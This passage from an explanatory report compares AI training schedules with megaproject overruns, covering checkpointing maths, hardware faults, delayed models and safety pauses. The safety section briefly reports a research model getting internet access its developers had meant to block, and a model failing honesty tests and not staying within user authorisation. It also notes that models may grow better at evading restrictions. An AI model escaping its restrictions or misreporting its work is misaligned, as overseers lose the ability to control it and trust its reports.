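Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the tail to dependencies between components. A large IT system consists of many programs that exchange data, so a change to one can force changes in others. The researchers simulated a system of 300 components, each budgeted at one unit of money. About half had no links, most of the others affected between one and five components, one affected 25, and one affected 75. In every run, one random component went over budget, and the overrun spread along the links. If a component ends up costing 100 units and nothing depends on it, the whole system costs a third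 more than planned. If the same overrun spreads to 75 other components, the system costs 26 times the planned amount.

After 5,000 runs, the simulated costs also had a power-law tail. This shows that links between components could produce the pattern, but not that they caused it in real projects. The researchers built the two highly connected components into the model and assumed that an overrun spreads at full strength. The simulated tail also begins at about 29 times the planned cost, while the real one begins at twice that cost. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested the mechanism on actual projects.

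If the explanation is right, a large software system that has to be delivered once and whole is at risk, like a fusion reactor, because none of it is useful until its parts work together. The British government's National Programme for IT, which began in 2002, was meant to give England's health service shared patient records, appointment booking and electronic prescriptions. By 2011 the budget had grown from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion, and the government decided to dismantle the programme. Ansar and Flyvbjerg report that even generous estimates put the benefits at about a quarter of the cost.

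The evidence on ready-made software is mixed. In the IT study, projects to install enterprise resource planning systems, which are standard packages for accounts, orders and stock, cost an average of 30% more than planned, compared with 120% for supply-chain systems. But in *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013) found that public-sector projects with standard software were more likely to go badly over budget than public-sector projects as a whole. One possible reason is that the buyer still has to connect the standard product to its other systems.

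### How late software projects are

All of these software results concern money, and cost is a poor substitute for time. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 IT projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*. The worst sixth cost three times their budget on average but took only about 1.7 times as long as planned. Nuclear plants, dams and NASA missions show the same pattern, with schedule overruns about half to two thirds as large as cost overruns. Cost may grow faster because managers can pay for more staff to protect a date. The pattern does not hold for projects that stay on budget. The typical public-sector IT project in *Overspend?* had no cost overrun, but projects took 24% longer than expected on average.

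The schedule tail is also thinner than the cost tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had planned and actual durations for 962 projects in the 2022 study, and the overruns again fit a power law. Each doubling of the ratio of actual to planned duration makes projects about five times rarer, compared with 2.5 times for cost. The tail begins at 1.08 times the planned duration. If the fitted curve is right, about a quarter of the projects in it take more than twice as long as planned, and about 5% take more than four times as long. By the same formula, about 41% of the projects in the cost tail cost more than double the amount at which that tail begins.

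The researchers also list earlier studies of software schedules, most of them small.

| Projects in the study | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|
| 106 projects at one company | 100% |
| 89 in-house applications at 89 firms | 23% |
| 72 systems in 23 organisations | 22% |
| 32 applications in 5 organisations | 22% |
| 42 projects: those with a flexible method | 10% |
| 42 projects: those with a sequential method | 15% |

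Most of the average overruns are between 10% and 25%, well below those for nuclear plants and dams. But the slowest project at the single company took nearly seven times as long as planned, and the worst of the 72 systems overran by 525%.

The 42 projects come from interviews with managers by the Norwegian researchers Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold and Magne Jørgensen. Teams using a sequential method finish the specification, design, programming and testing in that order and deliver at the end, while teams using a flexible method build and revise the software in stages. On average, flexible projects needed 9% more work than estimated and sequential ones needed 29% more. The gap in schedule was only five percentage points. Working in stages therefore seems to save more labour than calendar time, although the sample is small and managers may have chosen flexible methods for easier projects. The 2022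 study cannot test this because its data do not distinguish between the two methods.

AI developers are closer to the flexible group, because they can test a model during training and release an intermediate version. An AI project meant to deliver one finished system that several governments had specified in advance would be closer to the sequential group.

### Selection, baselines and private data

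Owners decide whether to share their records, so the sample may not be typical. For the IT study, only 29 of the 367 firms asked for data agreed, and the researchers left out cancelled projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that both facts make overruns look smaller than they are, because firms that keep careful records probably manage projects better and cancelled projects are usually in trouble. But the wider database also draws on auditors' reports, and auditors may pay more attention to projects that go wrong. The best evidence that voluntary sharing did not skew the results comes from the federal agencies, which had to release their data under freedom of information law and so could not share only their successes. Their cost overruns did not differ significantly from those of the firms that chose to take part.

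The size of an overrun also depends on the baseline, as it did for ITER. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) found that cost overruns in Dutch transport projects arise mainly before construction begins. A baseline at the final investment decision leaves out much of that early growth. Flyvbjerg defends this baseline because it tests whether decision makers had good information when they committed the money. A forecaster who starts from an earlier promise, such as a date in a political speech, should expect a larger overrun than these averages.

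Averages also change with the sample. Rail's average cost overrun was 45% in the team's first database, 34% in a later database of 806 projects (*Geographical Variation in Project Cost Performance*, 2013), and 39% in the 2026 table. In the Dutch study's comparison of transport types, rail had the largest average overrun worldwide but the smallest in the Netherlands. The ranking of project types therefore isn't fixed, and it may differ in a country with experienced builders.

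The database is largely private, so outsiders cannot check how the team classified individual projects or which estimates it used as baselines. Flyvbjerg's team reports that its results hold across data sources, project sizes and periods, but it ran those tests itself. The team writes that nobody should fully accept the theory based on one dataset, and asks other researchers to repeat the test with their own data. The Boston University study partly does this for energy. Its average nuclear cost overrun is 102.5%, fairly close to Flyvbjerg's 120%, and solar power and transmission are also among its best performers. For software, the team asked in 2022 for other researchers to assemble datasets of similar size. The earlier schedule studies, with at most 106 projects each, are too small to check the shape of the tail.

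## Hardware faults during a training run and what a restart costs

Chips fail during almost every large training run, and a single failure can stop all the work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of pretraining Meta's Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Unexpected interruptions occurred about every three hours, yet the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work. Recovery was this easy because a training run can return to an earlier saved state without anyone having to take apart finished work.

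### What happens when a chip fails

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. In each step of a training run, every GPU uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The GPUs then add up their results and all apply the same change. The sum needs a result from every GPU, so when one fails, thousands of healthy ones sit idle. Recovery has five steps. The times for these steps come from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes training at the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

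1. Monitoring software detects the failure. This takes about a minute if the chip reports an error, but a job that hangs silently may go unnoticed until a timeout after 30 or 60 minutes.
2. Automatic tests or engineers find the faulty machine. This usually takes 2 to 15 minutes, although one silent hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose.
3. The scheduling software stops the job and replaces the machine with a spare.
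4. The machines reconnect to one another and load the last checkpoint.
5. The run repeats the steps it had done since that checkpoint, and then continues.

Spare machines cost little compared with waiting for repairs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 60 machines, with 480 GPUs in total, and keeping four more machines in reserve. Some failures don't require a spare because the same hardware works again after a restart. *Leto* (2026) cites figures showing that these made up 23% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

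*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, gives the most detailed account of how much time a restart takes. Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs in 21.9 days, with 103 restarts. The median time from a failure to the next training step was 9.7 minutes, but the restarted job took a median of another 50 minutes to reach 95% of its full speed. A typical restart therefore stopped or slowed training for roughly an hour. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before it had regained full speed.

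A training run can continue on other machines after a fault because a checkpoint contains everything the run has produced so far: the parameters, the internal state of the training algorithm and the position in the data. Beam's checkpoint was 7.7 terabytes, and any suitable set of machines could load it. Reflection's staff or the supplier could therefore repair a broken machine while the run continued, and the machine had to pass a test of two hours or more before it could return. ITER's engineers had no equivalent of a checkpoint for the module with the cracked pipes, so they had to take it apart.

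### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent saving wastes time if training has to pause for each save, and infrequent saving means that each failure destroys more work. J. W. Young worked out the best compromise in 1974, and J. T. Daly later refined it to include recovery time. Let C be the time that training pauses to save a checkpoint, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure strikes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys T/2 of work every M minutes. The total loss is

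C/T + T/(2M).

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the Young–Daly rule:

T = √(2 × C × M).

If saving takes 1 minute and failures come every 180 minutes, the best interval between saves is √360, or about 19 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then take up 1/19 + 19/360, or about 10.5%, of the time. If each restart takes 10 minutes, restarts add 10/180, or 5.6 percentage points, for a total of about 16%. Halving or doubling the interval raises the 10.5% to only about 13%. Daly's version of the rule lengthens the interval by about half a minute in this example.

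Llama 3 had about the same time between failures as this example but lost less than 10% in total. Saving in the background is one way to reduce the loss, since a full save may then take several minutes but pause training for only seconds (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024, *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*). If the pause lasts one second, the best interval in the example falls to about two and a half minutes and the loss to 1.4%. Restart time then matters most, and the rule doesn't help to shorten it.

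### Useful time in published runs

Smaller and older runs had fewer failures in total, but not always fewer per GPU. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a run on 384 GPUs that lost one or two GPUs a week and saved its progress every three hours. Two failures a week would destroy about three hours of work on average, or 2% of the week. *OPT* (2022) reports that during two months of training OPT-175B on 992 GPUs, hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the run manually at least 35 times. Each time, they paused the run and searched for faulty machines. They removed more than 100 machines and estimated that the run had also restarted automatically more than 70 times. Together, these restarts were nearly four times as frequent per GPU as the unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training.

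Later runs on far more chips have mostly spent over 90% of their time on useful work. The table adds a ByteDance run from Wan and colleagues, a Meta job described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), and the Google model in *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

| Training run | Number of chips | Useful share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 54 days | about 16,000 | over 90% |
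| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | 97% |
| Meta, a recurring job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | 93% |
| Beam, all 21.9 days | 6,144 | 77% |
| Beam, last 3.4 days | 6,144 | 92% |

The developers use different measures. Google's figure is the share of time the chips spent computing, while Reflection also counts as lost any work discarded in a restart and 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other purposes. Excluding those 1.7 days, Beam's useful share was about 83%, with 3.3 days lost to faults. At the median restart time, the 103 restarts would have taken only about 17 hours in total, so most of the loss must have come from repeated work and a few long stoppages. Several power failures took down Reflection's entire fleet.

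These percentages exclude the slow return to full speed after a restart. Beam's chips ran at 21% of their theoretical peak when training was steady, but averaged only 18% once Reflection included those slow periods. By that measure, the 21.9 days produced about as much as 14.5 days at full speed.

If a planner had ignored interruptions, Beam's useful share of 77% would have meant a schedule overrun of about 30%, slightly more than the median dam's 27%, but the delay would have been only five days. A developer that knows its failure rate from earlier runs can include those days in the plan and avoid the overrun. Reflection's engineers expected frequent interruptions from experience and had shortened the restart procedure before the run began. For the last fifth of the run, they relaunched with a set of fixes, which raised the useful share from 73% to 92%.

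### Larger clusters

If each chip fails at the same average rate, doubling the number of chips halves the average time between failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. A restart takes up to 10 minutes at that size, partly because the time to reconnect the GPUs rises from 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds with 98,000. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 useful minutes in every 18, or 44%.

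The 44% may be too pessimistic, unless the larger cluster was much less reliable than Meta's 32,000-GPU job, which had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, if each server holds eight GPUs, a 100,000-GPU job would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, and 10-minute restarts would still leave 80% of the time useful.

Engineers have responded by making training more modular. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 keep training, and the failed group later copies the current state from a healthy one. In a test, removing and restoring a group stalled the whole job for about three minutes instead of ten, which would raise the useful share from 44% to 80%. They could run only one short test at that scale. They checked whether missing groups harmed the model by training much smaller models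 on 256 GPUs, and found no lasting difference. Google used a similar method for Gemini 2.5, and each interruption lasted tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

Nobody has published the share of time spent on useful work in a full training run on several hundred thousand chips. Google DeepMind simulated such runs in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). With 2.4 million chips, a single group that could keep running with fewer chips after a failure did useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for 16 loosely connected groups. The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, about six times the failure rate in Llama 3's training, so real runs might do better.

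Hardware faults can disrupt post-training less than pretraining. In Beam's four-week reinforcement learning run, about 80% of the machines produced the model's attempts at tasks, and the rest updated its parameters. When a machine in the larger group failed, the run lost some attempts and continued. Only about 16% of failures forced a restart of the training job itself.

New or shared computers can add delays. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a brand-new cluster, which made faulty GPUs and maintenance stops more likely. After the cluster opened to other users, each restarted job had to queue until enough machines were free. A joint project that shares its computers could face the same queues, unless its training runs have priority.

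### Faults that a restart does not cure

Restarting from a checkpoint works after a machine fault, unless the error has already reached the model and been saved in the checkpoint.

In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the next exchange of results spreads them to every other chip. Google estimated that this corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini training, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions from silent corruption or invalid numbers, which engineers traced to seven machines. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters suddenly jumped to enormous values.

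If an error takes longer to detect than the interval between checkpoints, the newest checkpoint may be corrupt, so Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping several. Developers also try to catch errors sooner. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Google's software immediately repeats any step with suspicious results, and its newest training chips recheck a random sample of their own calculations when idle.

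Training can also go wrong when every chip works. The loss, a measure of how bad the model's predictions are, normally falls during training but sometimes shoots up and stays high, which is called divergence. If engineers reload the last checkpoint and change nothing, the loss may well diverge again. When OPT-175B's loss diverged, engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Llama 3 had few loss spikes, and none needed intervention. To find unstable designs early, Reflection tested each proposed change on a series of small models before using it in the full run, as a builder might test a technique on a scale model.

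A flaw in the training data may take the most work to undo, because it can go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose a faulty batch of text enters on day 10 and a researcher finds it on day 40. A complete fix would mean returning to the checkpoint from day 10, if it still exists, and repeating 30 days of training. Developers can often accept a partial fix instead. When Meta's researchers found that some of Llama 3's data was lower quality, they used less of it in the rest of the run.

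Developers also restart runs to make deliberate changes. Of the incidents that ByteDance recorded in three months, 17% were manual restarts to adjust code or data. Changing the data mixture requires only a restart, unlike ITER's late change to its first wall. But the old parameters may not fit a new model architecture, so developers may have to begin training again.

### The length of runs and the cost of a retry

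The longer a run, the more a complete retry costs. The research institute Epoch AI examined 38 frontier language models released since 2020 and found that training time had multiplied by about 1.4 each year. It expects training times to stop growing at around nine months, because beyond that a developer would do better to wait and start with improved methods and chips.

A simple calculation shows why. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. Together, these make a dollar about 4.05 times as effective each year. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts D years before it. The run gets D years of computing, but with methods and chips that are 4.05^D times less effective than those available at the end. Its result is therefore proportional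 to

D × 4.05^(−D),

which is greatest when D = 1/ln(4.05) ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, but the range for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit is soft, since by the same formula a run of 6 or 12 months achieves about 94% as much as the ideal one, and an 18-month run about 70%. The formula assumes that developers freeze their methods and equipment at the start. Epoch AI thinks developers could add new chips during a run, and ByteDance's engineers improve their software between restarts, so somewhat longer runs might make sense. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the limit. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be under six months.

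A longer run gives serious flaws more time to appear, and each flaw can destroy more work. Suppose, with invented figures, that every month brings a 2% chance of a flaw that forces a complete restart. A two-month run has a 4% chance of one and loses a month on average when it happens, so the expected loss is about a day, or 2% of the run. A nine-month run has a 17% chance and loses four and a half months on average, so the expected loss is about three weeks, or 8% of the run. A flaw discovered on the last day would destroy nine months of work. That is a serious delay for a developer racing others, though much shorter than the three years that ITER expected to lose to its repairs. The developer could also lose the full nine months if the run finishes without a fault but the model is disappointing.

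## Models that arrived late, were abandoned or were held back

A developer can restart from a checkpoint when a broken chip stops a run, but that doesn't help when a run finishes normally and produces a disappointing model. The developer can then release the model anyway, keep improving it, or abandon it and train another. Any resulting delay matters less if the developer has other runs under way, so a forecaster has to look at all of a developer's runs.

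### Six runs in a year

Suppose a developer makes six training runs a year, each two months long, and each has a 25% chance of producing nothing useful. These figures are invented. On average, 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 runs are useful. If the runs fail independently, the chances of a bad year are:

- no useful run: 0.25⁶ ≈ 0.02%
- one useful run: 6 × 0.75 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.44%
- two useful runs: 15 × 0.75² × 0.25⁴ ≈ 3.30%

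The factors 6 and 15 are the numbers of ways that exactly one or exactly two of the six runs can be useful. The chances of zero, one or two useful runs add up to about 3.8%, so the developer has a 96% chance of at least three. The table compares this developer with one that makes fewer, longer runs.

| Runs in a year | Length of each | Useful runs on average | Chance that none is useful | Chance of at least six months of useful training |
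|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 4.5 | 0.02% | 96% |
| 3 | 4 months | 2.25 | 1.6% | 84% |
| 1 | 12 months | 0.75 | 25% | 75% |

Repetition makes a very bad year unlikely, but the average loss is three months of training in every row.

The example assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful. Successive runs at one company share data, software, researchers and usually much of the model's design, so one flaw can spoil several runs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw ruins all six runs, and that otherwise each run independently fails one time in six. Each run still has a 25% chance of failing (10% + 90% × 1/6), so the average is still 4.5 useful runs. But the chance of at least three useful runs falls from 96% to 89%, and the chance of none rises from 1 in 4,096 to 1 in 10.

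This version may be too pessimistic, because researchers who see two runs fail will look for the cause. SpaceX, for example, reached orbit after three failed launches. If a developer needs two lost runs to find and fix a shared flaw, it loses four months and still has time for four more runs that year.

### How many full-scale runs a developer can afford

Six full-scale runs a year is also too many for the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and a price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost

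70,000 × 120 × 24 × $2 ≈ $400 million.

Only three such runs would fit into a year on the same chips, even if the developer used them for nothing else.

Developers use most of their chips for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share that went to the final runs of released models at 9.6%. The same calculation gives 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and would be about 12% without it.

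Denain and Wu count a run as final only if it produced a released model, so the tenth of the budget that went to final runs doesn't measure what a failed full-scale run costs. The other 90% includes small experiments and artificial training data, but also models that the companies trained and never released. If OpenAI had abandoned a run as large as GPT-4.5's in 2024, the cost would be in that 90%.

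Still, nobody would spend $4.5 billion just to protect $500 million of final runs from failure, so much of the money must pay for the search for better methods. It is hard to plan how long this research will take, and a model can fall behind schedule before its final run begins.

A failed final run affects the schedule more than the budget. A second attempt at a $400 million run would have added 8% to OpenAI's $5 billion, but it would have delayed the model's release by about four months. The chips can do other work while researchers look for the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shares one pool of compute across all its work, and that customers want more compute than the company can supply. At least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in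 the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The company does not disclose the split between training and research, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2024 pattern still holds at the frontier.

### Six models that missed their dates

The table lists prominent models that missed a target date between 2024 and 2026. Some targets come from public statements and others from press reports that cite insiders.

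| Model and developer | Early target | Outcome | Released in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, OpenAI | mid-2024 | released 27 February 2025 | GPT-4o, o1 |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | "months" after February 2025 | released 7 August 2025 | o3, o4-mini |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta | April 2025 | not released | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick |
| R2, DeepSeek | May 2025 | not released under that name | an update to R1, then V3.1 |
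| Grok 5, xAI | end of 2025 | unreleased in mid-November 2026 | Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google | June 2026 | shelved | smaller Flash models, then Gemini 4 Argon |

Three of these models were late because they were not good enough. OpenAI developed GPT-4.5 under the name Orion, and its partner Microsoft had expected the model around the middle of 2024. In December 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs and that both had fallen short of what researchers hoped for. One problem was that the training data was less varied than they had thought. OpenAI eventually released the model as GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5, the name outsiders had expected, and withdrew it from its service for software developers less than five months later.

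Behemoth was the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models, with nearly two trillion parameters. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta moved its internal release target from April 2025 to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers struggled to make the model much better than earlier ones. Meta never released it and later moved to a new family of models called Muse. However, Meta had already trained the smaller Scout and Maverick models partly on Behemoth's outputs. Some failed runs therefore produce more than the "nothing useful" assumed in the six-run example.

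Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June. Business Today's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the model was weak at programming. In late June, Google added more programming examples to the training data, which helped less than it had hoped, and it reportedly began restarting training. *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, lists bureaucracy, a shortage of compute and the loss of staff as further internal causes. By August, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved the model and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially for a restricted group of users.

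In all three cases, one disappointment followed another. OpenAI's two large runs both fell short, Behemoth repeatedly missed internal targets, and Google's new data didn't fix the problem it was meant to fix. This is evidence against treating runs as independent, although these models are known because they went badly.

New equipment and software caused other delays. Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had planned to release R2 in early May and hoped to do so sooner. In August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on chips from China's Huawei, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips. Unfamiliar parts cause similar trouble in construction, but DeepSeek could return to its old equipment. It also kept releasing improved R1 and V3 models.

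Elon Musk said in 2025 that his company xAI would release Grok 5 by the end of that year. On 10 November 2026, he predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, within "2 or 3 months" (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). If Grok 5 appears on that schedule, it will be 12 to 14 months late. xAI has instead released a series of smaller updates, starting with Grok 4.5, which is built on a new base model with 1.5 trillion parameters. xAI tested Grok 4.5 privately at Tesla and SpaceX before its release (Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*).

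Musk has explained the delay to one of these updates, Grok 4.8. The News' *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes him as saying that engineers rewrote all the software for reinforcement learning and for running the model, "which took some extra time", and that some of the training data needed a lot of cleaning. The rewrite that caused part of the delay may speed up later models. Musk also sets the dates at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Ansar and Flyvbjerg attributed SpaceX's lateness mainly to his optimistic targets, which may also be part of the reason Grok 5 missed its date.

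The length of GPT-5's delay depends on the baseline, as ITER's does. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the model within months. In April, he said OpenAI would release o3 and o4-mini first because combining everything in one system was harder than expected, GPT-5 could be better than first planned, and the company wanted enough capacity to serve it. GPT-5 came out in August, which was hardly late by the February plan but more than a year late by the expectation that Orion would be GPT-5.

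OpenAI could probably have spent longer on GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although the whole project, including experiments, probably used more. Scaling up post-training would have taken more time and compute, and Epoch AI thinks market pressure led OpenAI not to wait.

These six models cannot show how often a run fails, because nobody publishes a list of attempted models. Outsiders usually learn of a failure only if the company has announced the model or an insider talks to a journalist. Abandoned models also have no finish date, so they would be missing from any average of schedule overruns, just as cancelled projects were missing from Flyvbjerg's IT data.

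### Delays that developers chose for safety

In 2026, several developers stopped training or withheld a model because they were worried about safety. These delays were partly voluntary, since a company with lower standards could have gone ahead.

OpenAI stopped training twice and withheld a model once in August and September. On 18 August, it said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Miranda (2026) attributes the pause to security risks that the company found in its next model, Astra, in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

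The next pause started on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access that its developers had meant to block. OpenAI stopped training its frontier models with reinforcement learning and using them internally, and resumed both on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to fix weaknesses and cut the models off from the internet. Outside evaluators reported further weaknesses in October. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

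At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra, depending on the intended day in October.

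OpenAI continued to release other models during that time, including GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to its list of releases. OpenAI describes Sol as nearly as capable as Astra, at a fifth of the price. A developer with several lines of models can hold one back and still release the others, much as a solar farm can sell electricity while one group of panels is under repair.

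Anthropic also paused part of its training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said that it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings, such as computer systems, in which a model attempts tasks. Anthropic still released new versions of Claude on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

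OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days, about 7% of a year. If all of the company's progress stopped during pauses, and it paused that long every year, its pace would be about 7% lower. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only part of the training and staff could analyse results and prepare later runs during the pauses. However, the largest run waited longer than two weeks.

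Safety delays will keep slowing the pace only if they recur. Cutting the models off from the internet is mostly a one-time job, because later runs can use the same protection. But if each new model is better at finding ways around its restrictions, developers may have to redo some of this work every time. Two months of extra work on every model would slow the pace far more than the 11 days OpenAI lost in September.

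### The frontier's pace during these delays

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is one way to check whether the field slowed down. It combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 125.8 when it came out in March 2023. The best score was 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra).

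Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. It kept rising while the six models in the table missed their dates. The rate was about 11 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and about 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Behemoth and R2 missed their dates during the slower period, but two intervals are too few to attribute the slower pace to those delays. A two-point difference in one score would change the rate for the earlier period by about three points a year.

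The index also gives a rough idea of how much a delay could matter. The frontier rises 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month. If every developer had made no progress during the seven weeks that OpenAI's customers may have waited for an improved Astra, the index would be about two points lower. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5.

The steady trend is evidence that the known delays of 2025 and 2026 did not push the field much below its recent pace. It doesn't prove that delays are harmless, because developers were also late in the years from which Epoch AI calculated the trend. Without any failed runs, the index might have risen by 20 points a year instead of 14.

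### How parallel developers hide one developer's delay

The lead on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. When one company was late, another usually released a better model within a couple of months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 while Google was struggling with Gemini 3.5 Pro. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days before OpenAI's next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

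Assembly at ITER starts when the last part arrives, whereas the AI frontier advances when the first developer delivers a better model. Suppose five developers plan to release equally good models on the same day, and each is three months late on average, with many short delays and a few long ones. If the delays are independent, the first model arrives about 18 days late on average. With the same distribution of delays, an assembly that needed 20 parts would start nearly 11 months late on average.

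Real developers are not equally good, so the effect of one developer's delay on the frontier depends on the gap between them. Suppose the leader plans to release a model in January, and its closest rival will release an equally capable one in March. If the leader is one month late, the frontier is one month late, but if the leader is six months late or abandons its model, the frontier is only two months late, because the rival's model arrives first. The frontier's delay is therefore the shorter of the leader's delay and the gap between the leader's planned release and the rival's release. When the lead changes every seven weeks, the rival is usually close behind.

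The protection is weaker if the rivals depend on the leader. Developers learn from one another's publications, and some train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to do this. If a leader falls behind or withholds its best model, these followers have less to copy and may slow down too. Denain and Wu expected companies that copy to spend less on experiments and a larger share of their total on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so it is unclear how much followers save by copying.

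A shared cause, such as a general shortage of chips or electricity or a law that stopped large training runs, would also delay every developer at once. A single joint project that replaced the private developers would remove the protection that rivals provide, unless it kept several competing teams. Separate companies could also give up that protection by agreement. According to Bloomberg, both OpenAI and Anthropic have said that it would make sense to pace development. If all the leading developers paused for the same three months, no rival would overtake the leader, and the frontier would fall a full three months behind.

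## Renting, buying or building compute

In the examples of failed and repeated runs, the developer already had its chips, but a new project has to get them first. It can rent them from a cloud provider, buy them for a building that already has power, or commission a new data center. If developers can rent as many chips as they need, past construction delays have little bearing on the pace of AI training, because someone else has already put up the building. In 2026 they could do this for small jobs but mostly not for the largest ones.

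### Renting from a cloud provider

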